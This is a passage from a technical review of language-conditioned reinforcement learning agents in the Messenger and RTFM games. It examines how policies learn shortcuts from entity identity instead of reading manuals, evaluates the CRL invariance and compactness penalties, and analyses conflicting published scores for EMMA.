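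Nguyen and Lee built their system on DreamerV3 but removed its decoder, which reconstructs the observation from the internal representation. They found that the decoder made the policy generalise worse. One possible reason is that the representation has to retain every entity's identity for the decoder to reconstruct the grid. They give no scores for a version with the decoder, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

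Nguyen and Lee also reran Dynalang, an older system of this type introduced in *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023). Dynalang predicts future observations from language and images together, and it outperformed language-conditioned policies in a simulated home where the agent receives hints in varied language. It has no separate step that links each entity to its sentence. They list its win rates on Messenger's test games as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 for the three stages, in a table where the other models' scores are percentages.

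These three numbers are almost certainly fractions rather than percentages, so Dynalang won about 3 or 4 per cent of episodes. Nguyen and Lee trained five copies of the model and measured each copy's win rate over 1,000 episodes, which makes 5,000 episodes per stage. A win rate of 0.03 per cent would mean one and a half wins in those 5,000 episodes. Either way, Dynalang did about as badly as an agent that acts at random.

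Nguyen and Lee suggest that Dynalang failed because nothing in its design links language to individual entities. That is plausible, but they do not report how often Dynalang won the training games in their rerun, so we can't tell whether it learned a shortcut or never learned to play Messenger well.

### Messenger-WM

Every test game in Messenger breaks the link between identity and role. The three Messenger-WM tests include both games that preserve the training patterns and games that break them, so the two can be compared. Zhang and colleagues trained several world models on 1,536 games and used them to train a policy for each test game. The policy practised only inside the world model, where an expert suggested the best action in each imagined situation. It then played the real game, where a perfect score is 1.5 points. The table shows average returns for 30 games per test, with margins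 of error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

| World model | New trio, familiar roles and movements | Familiar trio, new roles or movements | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Standard Transformer with manual | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT matches sentences to entities | 0.82 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| EMMA-based | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Perfect information about each sentence | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

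The harm from a shortcut depends on whether new games break the pattern it relies on. Without text, a world model can only predict that entities will behave as they did in training. These predictions worked reasonably well when the entities did behave that way, but when their roles or movements changed, the predictions caused the policy to lose more than it gained. In one game, the model treated a whale as an enemy and predicted that touching it would end the game, although the whale held the message.

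The standard Transformer had the manual and did nearly as well as the EMMA-based model with familiar roles, but it lost almost all of its return with new roles. One would expect this from a model that has the text but relies largely on identity. However, Zhang and colleagues picked one of their five training runs at random for this test, and the Transformer's quality varied widely between runs, so another run might have scored much higher or lower.

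In the ChatGPT version, ChatGPT decided which entity each sentence described, and the world model only had to learn what the rest of the sentence meant. ChatGPT identified all three entities in 93 per cent of the games with familiar trios and new roles or movements, but the policy still averaged −0.20. Zhang and colleagues blame ChatGPT's mistakes and the model's not learning names and roles together. Mistakes in 7 per cent of games can hardly explain such a low score, so a model can have the right sentence for nearly every entity and still fail when roles change. This model still had access to each entity's identity and may have relied on it, but it may also have been bad at picking out the words that describe roles.

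LED-WM's policy scored 1.31, 1.15 and 1.16 on the three tests, without an expert or any practice on the test games. Its score fell only a little even when trios, roles and movements were all new. Unlike Messenger's stage 2, Messenger-WM has training games with several combinations of movements, such as two entities that chase the agent and one that stands still. This supports the view that stage 2's single movement pattern hurt LED-WM there. But Messenger-WM also has about 35 times as many training games, so greater variety in roles may also have helped.

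### The missing experiment

Win rates show that a policy failed, but they leave open what it relied on. A more direct experiment would keep the observation fixed, swap two roles in the text and measure how the policy's actions change. Stage 1 is well suited to this because the entities stand still in different directions, so the agent's first move usually reveals its target. Suppose the dog is on the left and the mage is on the right. The manual t gives the message to the dog and makes the mage the enemy, while t′ swaps these roles. The effect of the swap is

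Δ = π(right | o, t′) − π(right | o, t).

Δ is exactly 0 for a policy that ignores the text and close to 1 for one that reads the manual and plays well.

As in the dog and wizard games, a policy that uses the manual as a game label could pass if t′ described another training game, so the experiment also needs manuals that describe new games:

- If t′ gives the dog and the mage roles that they never had in training, only a policy that reads should score close to 1.
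- If t′ combines familiar pairings of entity and role in a way that never occurred in training, a policy that has learned a response to each pairing should succeed as well, while one that relies on a label should often fail.

A reworded version of t would serve as a control.

Researchers could use these measurements to tell apart the two behaviors that might explain txt2π's results. They could also check whether EMMA's bad runs with negated sentences came from the same shortcut. They would need only saved copies of the models and edited manuals, with no new training.

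Researchers have run similar experiments on robot policies, such as the fruit experiment in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. Jiang and colleagues control the conditions more tightly. They record a policy's inputs during a successful run, then recompute its actions with a different instruction while keeping the images, the robot's state and the random noise the same. The Messenger studies don't report a measurement like this for txt2π.

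## Whether shortcuts also slow learning

Peng and colleagues claim that spurious correlations hurt training efficiency as well as transfer. The claim about efficiency needs separate evidence, because a policy can learn its training games quickly and still lose new ones. They expect better transfer from an invariant representation, which doesn't depend on which entities are in the game, and faster training from a compact one, which leaves out unnecessary detail.

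### Sharing experience between games

If the dog is the enemy in one game and the mage is the enemy in another, a policy that receives only roles gets the input "enemy" both times, so what it learns about avoiding the dog also applies to the mage. A policy that receives the entities' identities may have to learn each case separately. Hanjie and colleagues explain EMMA's success this way, saying that it only has to learn how to deal with an enemy, a message and a goal, and can reuse that knowledge across games.

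A policy that receives only roles treats all 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 of Messenger's role assignments as the same case. The agent trains on only 44 of them, so the full count overstates how much training the policy can save. Suppose it takes K episodes to learn one game, and L more to learn how to find the roles in the manual. A policy that learns every game separately needs about 44K episodes, while one that uses roles needs K + L. Using roles is faster if L is less than 43K.

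The real saving is probably smaller, because a policy that receives identities can still share some experience. There are only 12 × 3 = 36 pairings of entity and role, and walking to a cell takes the same moves whatever is in it.

G-ID receives a list of roles instead of a manual, so it has no language to learn, but it also receives the entities' identities. EMMA has to learn what the manual means, yet it found a good policy much faster. This suggests that sharing experience between entities saved more training than learning to read required.

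However, the counting argument implies that relying on identity can slow learning even without spurious correlations. If the agent trained on all 1,320 assignments, an entity's identity would no longer predict its role, but a policy that learned each assignment separately would have 30 times as many cases to learn as it has now.

### Slow learning without a generalisation gap

RTFM comes close to this situation, because none of its monsters is consistently friend or foe. Zhong and colleagues trained txt2π and five weaker models on the simplest version of the game, with five runs of each. Three of the weaker models were txt2π with one part removed. The table gives the percentage of games won.

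| Model | Training games | New games, same grid size | New games, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional model, text copied into every cell | 24 | 25 | 13 |
| FiLM | 49 | 49 | 32 |
| txt2π without attention from goal to document | 49 | 49 | 35 |
| txt2π without attention from grid to document | 49 | 49 | 40 |
| txt2π without visual features that modify the text | 49 | 49 | 35 |
| txt2π | 84 | 83 | 66 |

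On grids of the same size, the weaker models stopped improving at about a quarter or a half, but no model had a generalisation gap of more than one point. Whatever limited the weaker models did not make them worse at new assignments of teams and weaknesses. Slow learning and poor transfer are therefore separate problems, and slow learning alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

Zhong and colleagues observed that the weaker versions of txt2π often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster. Since the grid holds two items and two monsters, such an agent wins half its games. An agent that guessed both would win a quarter, which is close to the convolutional model's score. The correct monster is easier to identify than the correct item, because choosing the item also requires working out what beats the monster's element.

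When the agent guesses the item, it uses one part of the text and ignores another. The part it uses is just as helpful in new games, so guessing doesn't exploit a spurious correlation. This would explain why the win rate is the same in training games and new ones.

Differences between runs also suggest that models either learn the missing step or stall. In *SILG*, Zhong and colleagues trained a similar model five times on the simplest RTFM. It won 88.8 per cent of new games on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Four runs near 99 per cent and one near 49 would produce almost exactly these figures. When they gave the model a memory of earlier steps, the average rose to 99.2 per cent and the standard deviation fell to 0.7, which is consistent with no run stalling. They suggest that memory helps the agent escape policies that repeat the same actions.

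A win rate of one half could also come from choosing the right item and a random monster, or from running out of time in half the games. Zhong and colleagues describe the behaviour of the stalled models but don't report how often each choice was correct. Those counts would show which explanation is right. Another test would be to remove the wrong item from the grid, which should raise the win rate to nearly 100 per cent if the agent was guessing the item but leave it near 50 if it was guessing the monster.

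### txt2π and EMMA

In stage 1 of Messenger, txt2π needed about ten times as many steps as EMMA to learn the training games. Hanjie and colleagues attribute the slow learning to txt2π's design, which takes the manual as one continuous string and has no separate step for matching descriptions to entities. Txt2π also failed to transfer, but given this explanation, the two results may not show that the same shortcut caused both problems.

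Results from *SILG* support this explanation. When Zhong and colleagues joined all the text inputs into one string, their model did worse, especially in RTFM, where links between monsters and roles can't be the cause. Hanjie and colleagues also didn't tightly control their comparison between txt2π and EMMA. For example, they made the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, four times as high for txt2π.

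txt2π was slow in Messenger but learned faster than all its competitors in RTFM. Its repeated exchange between text and grid suits RTFM, where the agent has to combine several facts. EMMA's lookup suits Messenger, where one sentence usually gives an entity's role. Much of the difference in speed may therefore come from how well each architecture fits the game. The method of Peng and colleagues, which saved up to 70 per cent of training steps in RTFM, also brought a smaller gain in Messenger. One would expect the opposite if it worked mainly by removing spurious correlations, because Messenger is the game that has them.

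To isolate the effect of the correlations, researchers could train the same architecture on two sets of 48 Messenger games. In the first set, every entity would have each role four times, so identity would not predict role. In the second, each entity would usually have the same role. If the correlations slow learning to read, the model should need more training steps with the second set to reach a given win rate on the same test, in which identity doesn't predict role. The RTFM and Messenger studies don't report such an experiment.

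### Training in stages

A curriculum is a series of training tasks that become gradually harder. Zhong and colleagues found that txt2π needed one for the harder versions of RTFM. When it trained directly on a version with moving monsters for 100 million frames, it won 26 per cent of the training games. When it first trained on the simplest version for 100 million frames and then on the moving-monster version for 50 million, it won 85 per cent. On the full game with a 6×6 grid, its win rate was 23 per cent with direct training and 65 per cent with a four-stage curriculum. The four-stage curriculum used 250 million frames, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

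RTFM also has generalisation gaps in the full game. After the curriculum, txt2π won 55 per cent of new games on the 6×6 grid, 10 points less than in training. A version that finished its training on the 10×10 grid won 61 per cent of training games and 43 per cent of new ones. These averages are uncertain because win rates varied widely between the five runs.

Hanjie and colleagues also needed a curriculum in Messenger, where their EMMA model could not learn stage 2 without training on stage 1 first. Their stage 2 episodes last up to 64 steps instead of 4, so wins are rare early in training. Nguyen and Lee found that having few early wins also slowed LED-WM, which trained on stage 2 directly.

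However, when Peng and colleagues trained EMMA on stage 2 from scratch for 30 million steps, it won 96 per cent of the training games. This contradicts the claim that EMMA needs stage 1, although differences in training time or settings might explain why. Their EMMA won only 45 per cent of the test games, compared with 85 per cent for the EMMA that started with stage 1. If the two experiments are comparable, starting with stage 1 helped transfer more than it helped the final training score.

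The single movement pattern in stage 2 may be the reason. A model that starts there can rely on movement instead of names, as LED-WM seems to have done, whereas one that starts in stage 1 has to learn the names.

Some of the difficulty comes from having to learn a language. *Learning to Model the World with Language* reports that a version of Dynalang that learned its word vectors from scratch struggled with stage 2 when it had not trained on stage 1. It did much better after training on 2 million short stories written by GPT-4. These general stories can't have changed which entities had which roles in the training games, so they probably helped by teaching the model how language works.

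### When a shortcut speeds up learning

A shortcut can also make an agent improve faster at first. In the earlier small model of the dog and wizard games, the weight c controls "go to the dog" and the product of u and w controls reading. We can follow this model's expected gradients over time and compare it with a model in which c stays at zero, so that only reading is possible. Training time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

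| Training time | Games won, shortcut possible | Games won, only reading possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 83% |

The shortcut gives the first model an early lead but slows its learning to read. The weights u and w take almost 40 per cent longer to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, because the model already wins many games and changing them improves its results less. Whether the shortcut speeds up or slows down learning depends on when we measure performance.

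*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar effect in neural networks. Its experiments varied how simple a spurious feature was and how strongly it predicted the correct answer. The networks learned the features that determine the answer more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more predictive. The paper also analyses the effect mathematically for XOR, a rule in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, as it does in the dog and wizard games. The networks kept the spurious features even after fully learning the ones that determine the answer, so a policy that eventually learns to read may still retain its old shortcut. But these experiments did not involve agents that read manuals.

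Experiments with Messenger also suggest that learning speed and transfer can conflict. The basic model in *SILG* quickly overfitted to the training roles, while the version that transferred better learned very slowly. Nguyen and Lee found that removing the decoder from their world model improved transfer but slowed training. To compensate, they trained the model to predict rewards several steps ahead.

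The most striking case is Dynalang, which compresses the observation and the text into one representation. It learned Messenger's training games faster than EMMA and made progress on stage 3, where EMMA barely did. But when Nguyen and Lee retrained it, it won almost none of the new games.

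## Removing instance-specific information from the representation

If information about particular entities and texts leads policies to learn shortcuts, removing it should help them transfer. Peng and colleagues tested this with conceptual reinforcement learning (CRL), which replaces each entity on the grid with a learned description of its role in the game and penalises any other information in the description. CRL beat earlier methods in RTFM and Messenger, but its clearest win in Messenger depends on a score for EMMA that conflicts with the one EMMA's designers published.

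### Replacing entities with concepts

CRL imitates the way people group things. A player who meets a dozen kinds of monster can think of them all as enemies and treat them alike. A concept, in this method, is a property that different entities can share, such as a role. The encoder, the part of the network that processes the inputs, gives each entity a fixed number m of concepts, each of which is a vector. Nobody tells the encoder what the concepts should mean. It works in levels:

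1. A small network turns the embedding of entity eᵢ into a query. Two GRUs, which are networks that process a text word by word, turn the text into keys and values. Attention averages the values that match the query, and the result becomes the entity's first concept.
2. Each later level builds its query from the entity and the concepts found so far. A self-attention step lets the query for one entity depend on the others.
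3. The encoder joins the m concepts and puts them in the entity's cell in place of its embedding.
4. The policy chooses an action from this new grid, without separate access to the original observation or the text.

In symbols, with cᵢⱼ for the j-th concept of entity i:

q₁ = MLP(eᵢ)

qⱼ = SelfAttn(eᵢ, cᵢ₁, …, cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) for j > 1

t′ᵢⱼ = Attention(qⱼ, GRU_key,ⱼ(t), GRU_val,ⱼ(t))

MLP stands for the small network, and the encoder computes cᵢⱼ from t′ᵢⱼ.

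The levels matter most in RTFM, where the first can mark the fire goblin as the target and the second can use that result to mark the fanatical sword as the right item.

As in EMMA, the policy never receives the entity's symbol, but it can still receive some information about the entity's identity, which the penalties are meant to remove.

### The two penalties

The first penalty is for invariance. It pushes down the mutual information between an entity e and its concept c:

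I(e; c) = E[ log( p(e, c) / (p(e) p(c)) ) ]

This is zero if the concept reveals nothing about which entity it belongs to. Calculating it would require the exact probabilities, so Peng and colleagues use an existing technique called CLUB, which estimates an upper limit. An extra network q learns to predict concepts from entities. From N pairs of entity and concept, the method then computes

I_CLUB = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log q(cᵢ | eᵢ) − log q(cⱼ | eᵢ) ].

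The first term measures how well an entity predicts its own concept, and the second measures how well it predicts a concept picked at random. The two terms are equal on average if the entity contains no information about the concept.

In the four dog and wizard games, suppose the concept is the entity's true role. The dog is the goal in three quarters of the games and the wizard in one quarter, so an accurate q predicts an entity's usual role with a probability of 0.75. The first term averages −0.81 bits and the second −1.21, which gives an estimate of 0.40 bits. The true mutual information is

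1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits.

CLUB never underestimates the mutual information if q has learned the exact probabilities. If q is a poor predictor, the estimate can be too low, and the penalty can then miss information about identity in the concepts.

The second penalty is for compactness, and it limits how much information the concepts take from the text. The encoder doesn't output a concept directly. For each number in the concept it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the number from the corresponding normal distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a standard normal one:

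KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the number is noise and carries no information from the text. Suppose the encoder signals a role with μ = 1 for the goal and μ = −1 for the enemy, and σ = 0.5 for both. The sign is then right about 98 per cent of the time, and the penalty is about 1.2 bits. Storing a useless word the same way adds the same penalty but earns no reward, so dropping it improves the training objective.

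This is a version of the information bottleneck, which normally has a second term to preserve information that predicts the right output. Peng and colleagues leave that term out because the reward already favours useful information. The complete loss, which training minimises, is

L = L_RL + α₁ L_CLUB + α₂ L_VIB,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_VIB is the compactness penalty, and α₁ and α₂ are weights that the researchers choose.

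In principle, the invariance penalty discourages the shortcut of going to the dog in every game. The shortcut requires concepts that identify the dog, which takes 1 bit, whereas going to the goal requires only the role, which carries 0.19 bits about identity. The shortcut therefore incurs a larger penalty, and it also earns less reward.

### Results in RTFM

Peng and colleagues trained CRL five times on each version of RTFM with a 6×6 grid. They did the same for txt2π or took its results from earlier work. The table gives the percentage of games won. In the last two columns, the policy trained first on the simplest version and then on the harder one.

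| Version of the game | txt2π from scratch (100M steps) | CRL from scratch (30M) | txt2π after the simplest version (50M more) | CRL after the simplest version (30M more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84 | 93 | – | – |
| Moving monsters | 26 | 36 | 85 | 89 |
| Several monsters per team | 25 | 33 | 82 | 96 |
| Varied wording | 45 | 38 | 78 | 97 |
| Moving monsters, several per team | 23 | 17 | 64 | 85 |
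| Several per team, varied wording | 25 | 20 | 52 | 87 |
| Moving monsters, varied wording | 23 | 17 | 53 | 85 |
| All three changes | 23 | 16 | 40 | 86 |

On the simplest version, CRL won more games after 30 million steps than txt2π did after 100 million, which is the 70 per cent saving in the paper's abstract. CRL's results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points against 20 for txt2π. Part of CRL's advantage may therefore be that none of its runs got stuck. In *SILG*, Zhong and colleagues also kept runs from getting stuck, but by giving a similar model a memory instead of using the penalties.

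The largest difference is on the hardest version, where CRL won 86 per cent of games and txt2π won 40 per cent. Both policies trained for millions of steps on the harder version before the final score, though Peng and colleagues describe these results as transfer. The results show that what CRL learned in the simple game gave it a better start, but not how well it would have played the harder game without practice.

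We also doubt that the table measures performance on unseen games. Where we can compare them, its figures for txt2π match the win rates on training games in the original RTFM experiments. RTFM's new games also closely resemble its training games, so the table is better evidence about how fast CRL learns than about shortcuts.

CRL did badly when it wasn't trained on the simple game first. After 30 million steps it won 16 per cent of games on the hardest version. It was behind txt2π on five of the seven harder versions, but txt2π had over three times as much training. Removing instance-specific information from the representation evidently doesn't eliminate the need to learn RTFM in stages.

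Wang and colleagues avoided the need to train on simpler games first. Their manager, which chooses targets for a separate worker, won 84.2 per cent of games on the hardest 6×6 version. It reasons backwards from the monster to the weapon that beats it, and the method uses no penalties on information. When the manager reasoned forwards, the win rate was only 43 per cent, which suggests that the order of reasoning is a large part of what makes this game hard.

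The comparison with CRL isn't quite fair, because Wang and colleagues gave their system a list of the objects and their positions and trained the manager on 80,000 successful sequences from random play. Still, CRL's 86 per cent may be close to the most that an agent can achieve on the small grid. Even when their worker always received the correct target, it won only about 86 per cent of games there, mostly because monsters could trap it in a corner. On a 10×10 grid, where it had more room to escape, it won about 96 per cent.

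### Results in Messenger and without the penalties

Messenger tests the diagnosis better because its training games link identities to roles and its test games break those links. Peng and colleagues trained from scratch on each stage, did no further training on the test games, and report the following win rates in per cent.

| Stage | EMMA, training | EMMA, test | CRL, training | CRL, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
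| 1 | 98 ± 2.1 | 85 ± 1.4 | 98 ± 1 | 88 ± 2.5 |
| 2 | 96 ± 2 | 45 ± 12 | 98 ± 2 | 76 ± 5 |
| 3 | 19 ± 2.9 | 10 ± 0.8 | 43 ± 5 | 32 ± 1.9 |

The Stage 2 results best fit the diagnosis that spurious correlations hurt transfer. CRL and EMMA did almost equally well in training, but CRL's win rate on the test games was 31 percentage points higher. Its generalisation gap was 22 points, compared with 51 for EMMA.

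Stage 3 is harder to interpret. CRL won three times as many test games as EMMA, but its win rate fell slightly more from training to test, by 11 points against 9. CRL's win rate was 24 points higher than EMMA's in training and 22 points higher in the test, so much of the improvement could come from learning the game better. However, CRL kept about three quarters of its training win rate in the test and EMMA only about half, which suggests that CRL also transferred better.

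To test whether the penalties caused the improvement, Peng and colleagues trained the same architecture without them. In both games, its learning curves fell to about the level of the earlier methods. This is the best evidence in the paper for the penalties, because it rules out CRL's more elaborate encoder as the only cause of the improvement. It also supports the idea that training on reward alone does not produce a representation that transfers, even when the architecture would allow one.

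The experiment does not show why the penalties help. The main comparison removes both at once and leaves their separate effects to an appendix, so it can't distinguish the effect of invariance from that of compactness. A higher win rate also doesn't prove that the representation contains less information about identity, because the compactness penalty adds noise to the concepts, and noise during training often reduces overfitting of every kind. Measuring how well a new classifier could identify the entity from its concepts, with and without each penalty, would directly test whether the penalties remove that information.

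A plot of the concepts offers a partial check. Peng and colleagues plotted 1,000 concept vectors from RTFM games with t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. The points formed four clusters: target monsters, other monsters, useful items and useless items. Different entities with the same role landed in the same cluster, as one would hope. But a cluster can still contain traces of identity that a policy could use, and RTFM is the game in which identity doesn't predict role. The same plot for Messenger's training and test games would be more informative.

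The number of concepts also mattered. The researchers say RTFM needs two. With only one, CRL did clearly worse, presumably because it had no second level for working out which item was useful. With three or four, it learned slightly more slowly but performed about as well in the end. The researchers therefore recommend choosing too many concepts rather than too few.

### The conflict over EMMA's scores

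CRL's advantage in stage 2 depends on EMMA's score of 45 per cent. Hanjie and colleagues, who designed EMMA, reported a score of 85 per cent for it, which is higher than CRL's 76. If both tests were the same, EMMA, an older method without any penalties, had already done better than CRL.

Several other EMMA scores in the comparison also differ from the original ones, and some match figures that belong elsewhere in the original tables.

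| EMMA score | In the CRL comparison | In the original paper | Where the differing figure appears in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, training | 98 ± 2.1 | 88 ± 2.3 | txt2π's training score in stage 1 |
| Stage 1, test | 85 ± 1.4 | 85 ± 1.4 | – |
| Stage 2, training | 96 ± 2 | 95 ± 0.4 | No exact match |
| Stage 2, test | 45 ± 12 | 85 ± 0.6 | No match |
| Stage 3, training | 19 ± 2.9 | 22 ± 3.8 | EMMA's score on single-combination training games in stage 3 |
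| Stage 3, test | 10 ± 0.8 | 10 ± 0.8 | – |

Two scores match the right entries exactly, including the standard deviations, and two match the wrong ones. New experiments would be very unlikely to produce four such matches. Peng and colleagues probably copied the scores for stages 1 and 3 and made two mistakes, although their caption describes all the results as averages over five runs and the originals are averages over three.

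The mistakes do little harm to the argument. Neither affects a test score, and correcting the stage 1 training score would reduce EMMA's generalisation gap from 13 points to 3. Both methods would then have small gaps in stage 1, with no sign that CRL transferred better.

The stage 2 scores look more like they came from a new experiment. The training score resembles EMMA's 96 ± 0.2 on multi-combination games, which may be a coincidence, but the test score of 45 ± 12 does not appear in the original tables. The obvious difference is that the new EMMA started stage 2 without training on stage 1 first.

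This explains less than it seems to. The original EMMA couldn't learn stage 2 with straightforward training, and Wang and colleagues write that earlier methods achieved nothing substantial on Messenger this way. Yet the new EMMA won 96 per cent of its training games.

Another possibility is that the test games changed. Ecosyste.ms' *Messenger-EMMA*, a copy of the documentation for the game's code, lists an update on 15 June 2021 that added more combinations of movements to the stage 2 test. The code also includes a second stage 2 test called "state estimation", the phrase Hanjie and colleagues use for tests in which the entities' movements follow familiar rules. The 85 and 45 per cent figures would not conflict if the first came from an easier test. A difference that large is possible, since LED-WM's score depended just as strongly on whether the movements were familiar.

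But in the same paper, Hanjie and colleagues say that any combination of movements may occur in the test. Their other results fit that description, since even O-Map, which always receives the correct sentence, did worse on the stage 2 test than on the stage 1 test. So their 85 per cent already seems to come from the harder test.

Smaller differences in procedure could also matter. If Peng and colleagues tested the final version of EMMA rather than the one that did best on the validation games, that version might have overfitted. The game's code also sets no step limit, so each team has to choose its own. A short limit could make EMMA lose more games in the test than in training, because several entities may flee at once in the test games. These are guesses, and neither seems likely to account for 40 points alone.

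Later work doesn't settle the matter. Zhong and colleagues tested only stage 1 in *SILG* and quoted EMMA's original score of 85. Nguyen and Lee's table of test results lists EMMA twice, with and without staged training. The row with staged training contains EMMA's original training scores, 88, 95 and 22. The row without it contains the three test scores from the CRL paper, although Nguyen and Lee credit the row to Zhang and colleagues. Its stage 3 score, 10 ± 0.8, is the one that Hanjie and colleagues obtained with staged training. The table therefore suggests that staged training raised EMMA's stage 2 score from 45 to 95, but the published test scores are 45 and 85.

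None of these sources explains the 45 per cent, so the conflict remains unresolved. Anyone could easily check one side of it by running the trained stage 2 copy of EMMA, which comes with the Messenger code, on both versions of the test. Researchers could check the other side by training EMMA from scratch with several sets of random starting weights and publishing the training and test curves.

For now, the results support a narrower claim than the paper's. If the new EMMA runs were sound, CRL transfers much better than EMMA when both learn stage 2 from scratch. But EMMA with staged training has the higher published score, and its 85 per cent is close to O-Map's 87, so a penalty has little room to improve it. An obvious next experiment would be to give CRL the same staged training. The conflict doesn't arise in stage 3, where CRL's 32 per cent is well above EMMA's 10, even though EMMA had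 trained on the earlier stages first.

### The limits of an invariance penalty

Even if all the scores agreed, the invariance penalty would still penalize all information about identity, including information that a correct concept can't avoid carrying. In the dog and wizard games, the true role carries 0.19 bits of information about identity, so driving the penalty to zero would remove some correct information.

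Suppose the encoder marks one entity in each game as the goal and the other as the enemy, and the policy goes to the one marked as the goal. If the marks are independent of the entities' identities, the dog must be marked as the goal in exactly half of the training games. The dog is the goal in three quarters of them, so the encoder must be wrong in at least a quarter. The policy therefore wins at most 75 per cent of the training games, which is no better than always going to the dog.

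The best such encoder would do well in new games where the dog is always the enemy. It makes mistakes only in games where the dog is the goal, so it wins all of these new games if it reads their manuals correctly. A test that reverses the training pattern, as Messenger's does, can therefore fail to reveal the damage from an excessive penalty. The damage would appear in the training games or in new games that follow the old pattern.

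A moderate penalty avoids this. Let a win earn 1 point and a loss cost 1 point, and let the penalty be α points per bit of mutual information. If the encoder marks the dog as the goal with an overall probability s between 0.5 and 0.75, and makes no unnecessary mistakes, the expected score is

J(s) = (2s − 0.5) − α [ 1 + s log₂ s + (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) ].

The first part is the reward and the second is the penalty. When all marks are correct, s = 0.75. Increasing s up to 0.75 raises the score as long as the weight α is less than 2 / log₂ 3, or about 1.26. With a larger weight, the encoder scores higher if it sometimes gives the wrong role. At α = 2, for example, the best value of s is two thirds, so one game in twelve has a wrong mark.

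CRL seems to have stayed within this limit. It won 98 per cent of its training games in the first two stages of Messenger, so the penalty can't have removed much information about roles. The four clusters in RTFM also show that some information about identity survived. They separate monsters from items, and since a game has two of each, this gives 1 bit of information about an entity's identity. The agent needs that bit because it has to pick up items and attack monsters. In both games, the method works with a small but nonzero penalty, although Peng and colleagues describe the aim as making concepts and entities independent.

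In Messenger, correct roles probably reveal more about identity than in the dog and wizard games. An early version of the paper by Hanjie and colleagues describes each entity as having two of the three roles in training, with the third kept for validation and testing. If each entity has its two training roles equally often, and all three roles are equally common overall, the true role carries log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits about identity. A penalty that pushes the representation's information about identity toward zero would work against reading the role from the text to that extent.

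A better target would be the information about identity that remains once we know the role r:

I(e; c | r)

This penalty would be zero if the concept is the true role and about 0.81 bits if it is the entity's identity, so it would discourage the shortcut without discouraging the correct answer. Veitch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about predictive models. When a correlation comes from how the examples were selected, under certain assumptions an invariant model's output should be independent of the irrelevant feature among examples with the same correct answer, but not necessarily overall. The penalty is difficult to apply in CRL because the agent isn't given the roles during training. It might be able to infer some of them from rewards, for instance by treating an entity that ends the game with a reward of −1 as an enemy.

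Neither penalty can detect another kind of shortcut. An encoder could mark the dog as the enemy if the manual contains "Beware!" and as the goal otherwise, and mark the wizard the opposite way. In the four training games, it can produce exactly the same concepts as an encoder that reads the manual, so it earns the same reward, incurs the same penalties, and has the same total loss. But it fails in a new game where the dog is the enemy and the manual doesn't contain "Beware!"

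The penalties limit what the policy learns from the encoder, but the encoder still receives the whole text and every entity's identity. A policy can therefore satisfy both penalties and still use the text as a game label, as long as the encoder does the labelling. Preventing this requires something else, such as an attention mechanism that makes labelling difficult or a set of training games in which labelling doesn't help. CRL's 76 per cent in stage 2 suggests that its encoder interpreted most of the manuals correctly, but finding out how it handled the others would require a test with edited manuals.

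### Changing the games or the observation instead

Other researchers have tried to remove irrelevant information before it reaches the joint representation. In *Learning Invariable Semantical Representation from Language for Extensible Policy Generalization*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) use element randomisation, which keeps the instruction the same while varying things that should not matter, such as the layout or textures of the environment. A policy that relies on one layout fails in the others, so training favours policies that learn what the instruction means in all of them. Their system uses a high-level policy to turn the instruction into subgoals and a low-level policy to carry them out. The researchers report that the low-level policy coped reliably with changes to the environment and that the whole system could handle new tasks made up of subtasks it could already solve.

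This remedy changes the training data, so it avoids the conflict between invariance and correct roles. If the agent played game 4 as often as the other three dog and wizard games combined, the dog would be the goal half the time. Always going to the dog would win only half of these games, and an entity's true role would carry no information about its identity. An invariance penalty would then be harmless, and perhaps unnecessary.

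The drawback is that someone has to know what to vary and be able to vary it. Shuffling the starting positions, as Messenger already does, does not remove a link between the dog and its role. Playing some training games more often wouldn't be enough either, because certain pairings of entity and role never occur in Messenger's training games. The researchers would have to create new games, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible with a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

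In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Andi Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use a language model to simplify the observation. A person describes a task, and the language model selects the features of the scene that are relevant to it. The system hides the rest and trains a robot policy on the simplified observations to imitate a small number of demonstrations. In simulated robot tasks, these observations resembled ones that people had designed by hand but took far less time to produce. They also made the policies more robust to spurious correlations.

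Hiding features works well against noise. If a red bowl happens to stand next to the cup in every demonstration, hiding the bowl prevents the policy from relying on it. This method also needs no penalty weight, and a person can inspect what the system has hidden. But the language model has to judge correctly which features are relevant. In the version of Messenger with gold and traps, for example, the manual mentions neither, so a system that kept only what the manual mentions would hide both a source of reward and a danger.

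Hiding features also cannot break the link between the dog and its role. The agent has to see the dog to find the right sentence in the manual, so a language model that selects features well would leave the dog visible, and a policy could still learn to go to it every time. Preventing that shortcut requires either removing the dog's identity after the agent has used it, as EMMA and CRL try to do, or training across games in which the dog appears in every role.

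## The same failure in robot policies and language-model agents

The policies that play Messenger and RTFM are small networks trained in simple worlds, so a larger model with more prior knowledge might avoid their mistakes. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. It is built on a vision-language model pretrained on large collections of images and text. This pretraining should teach it what "red" and "cup" mean before it trains on any demonstrations, so if the robot reaches for the wrong object, unfamiliar words are probably not the cause.

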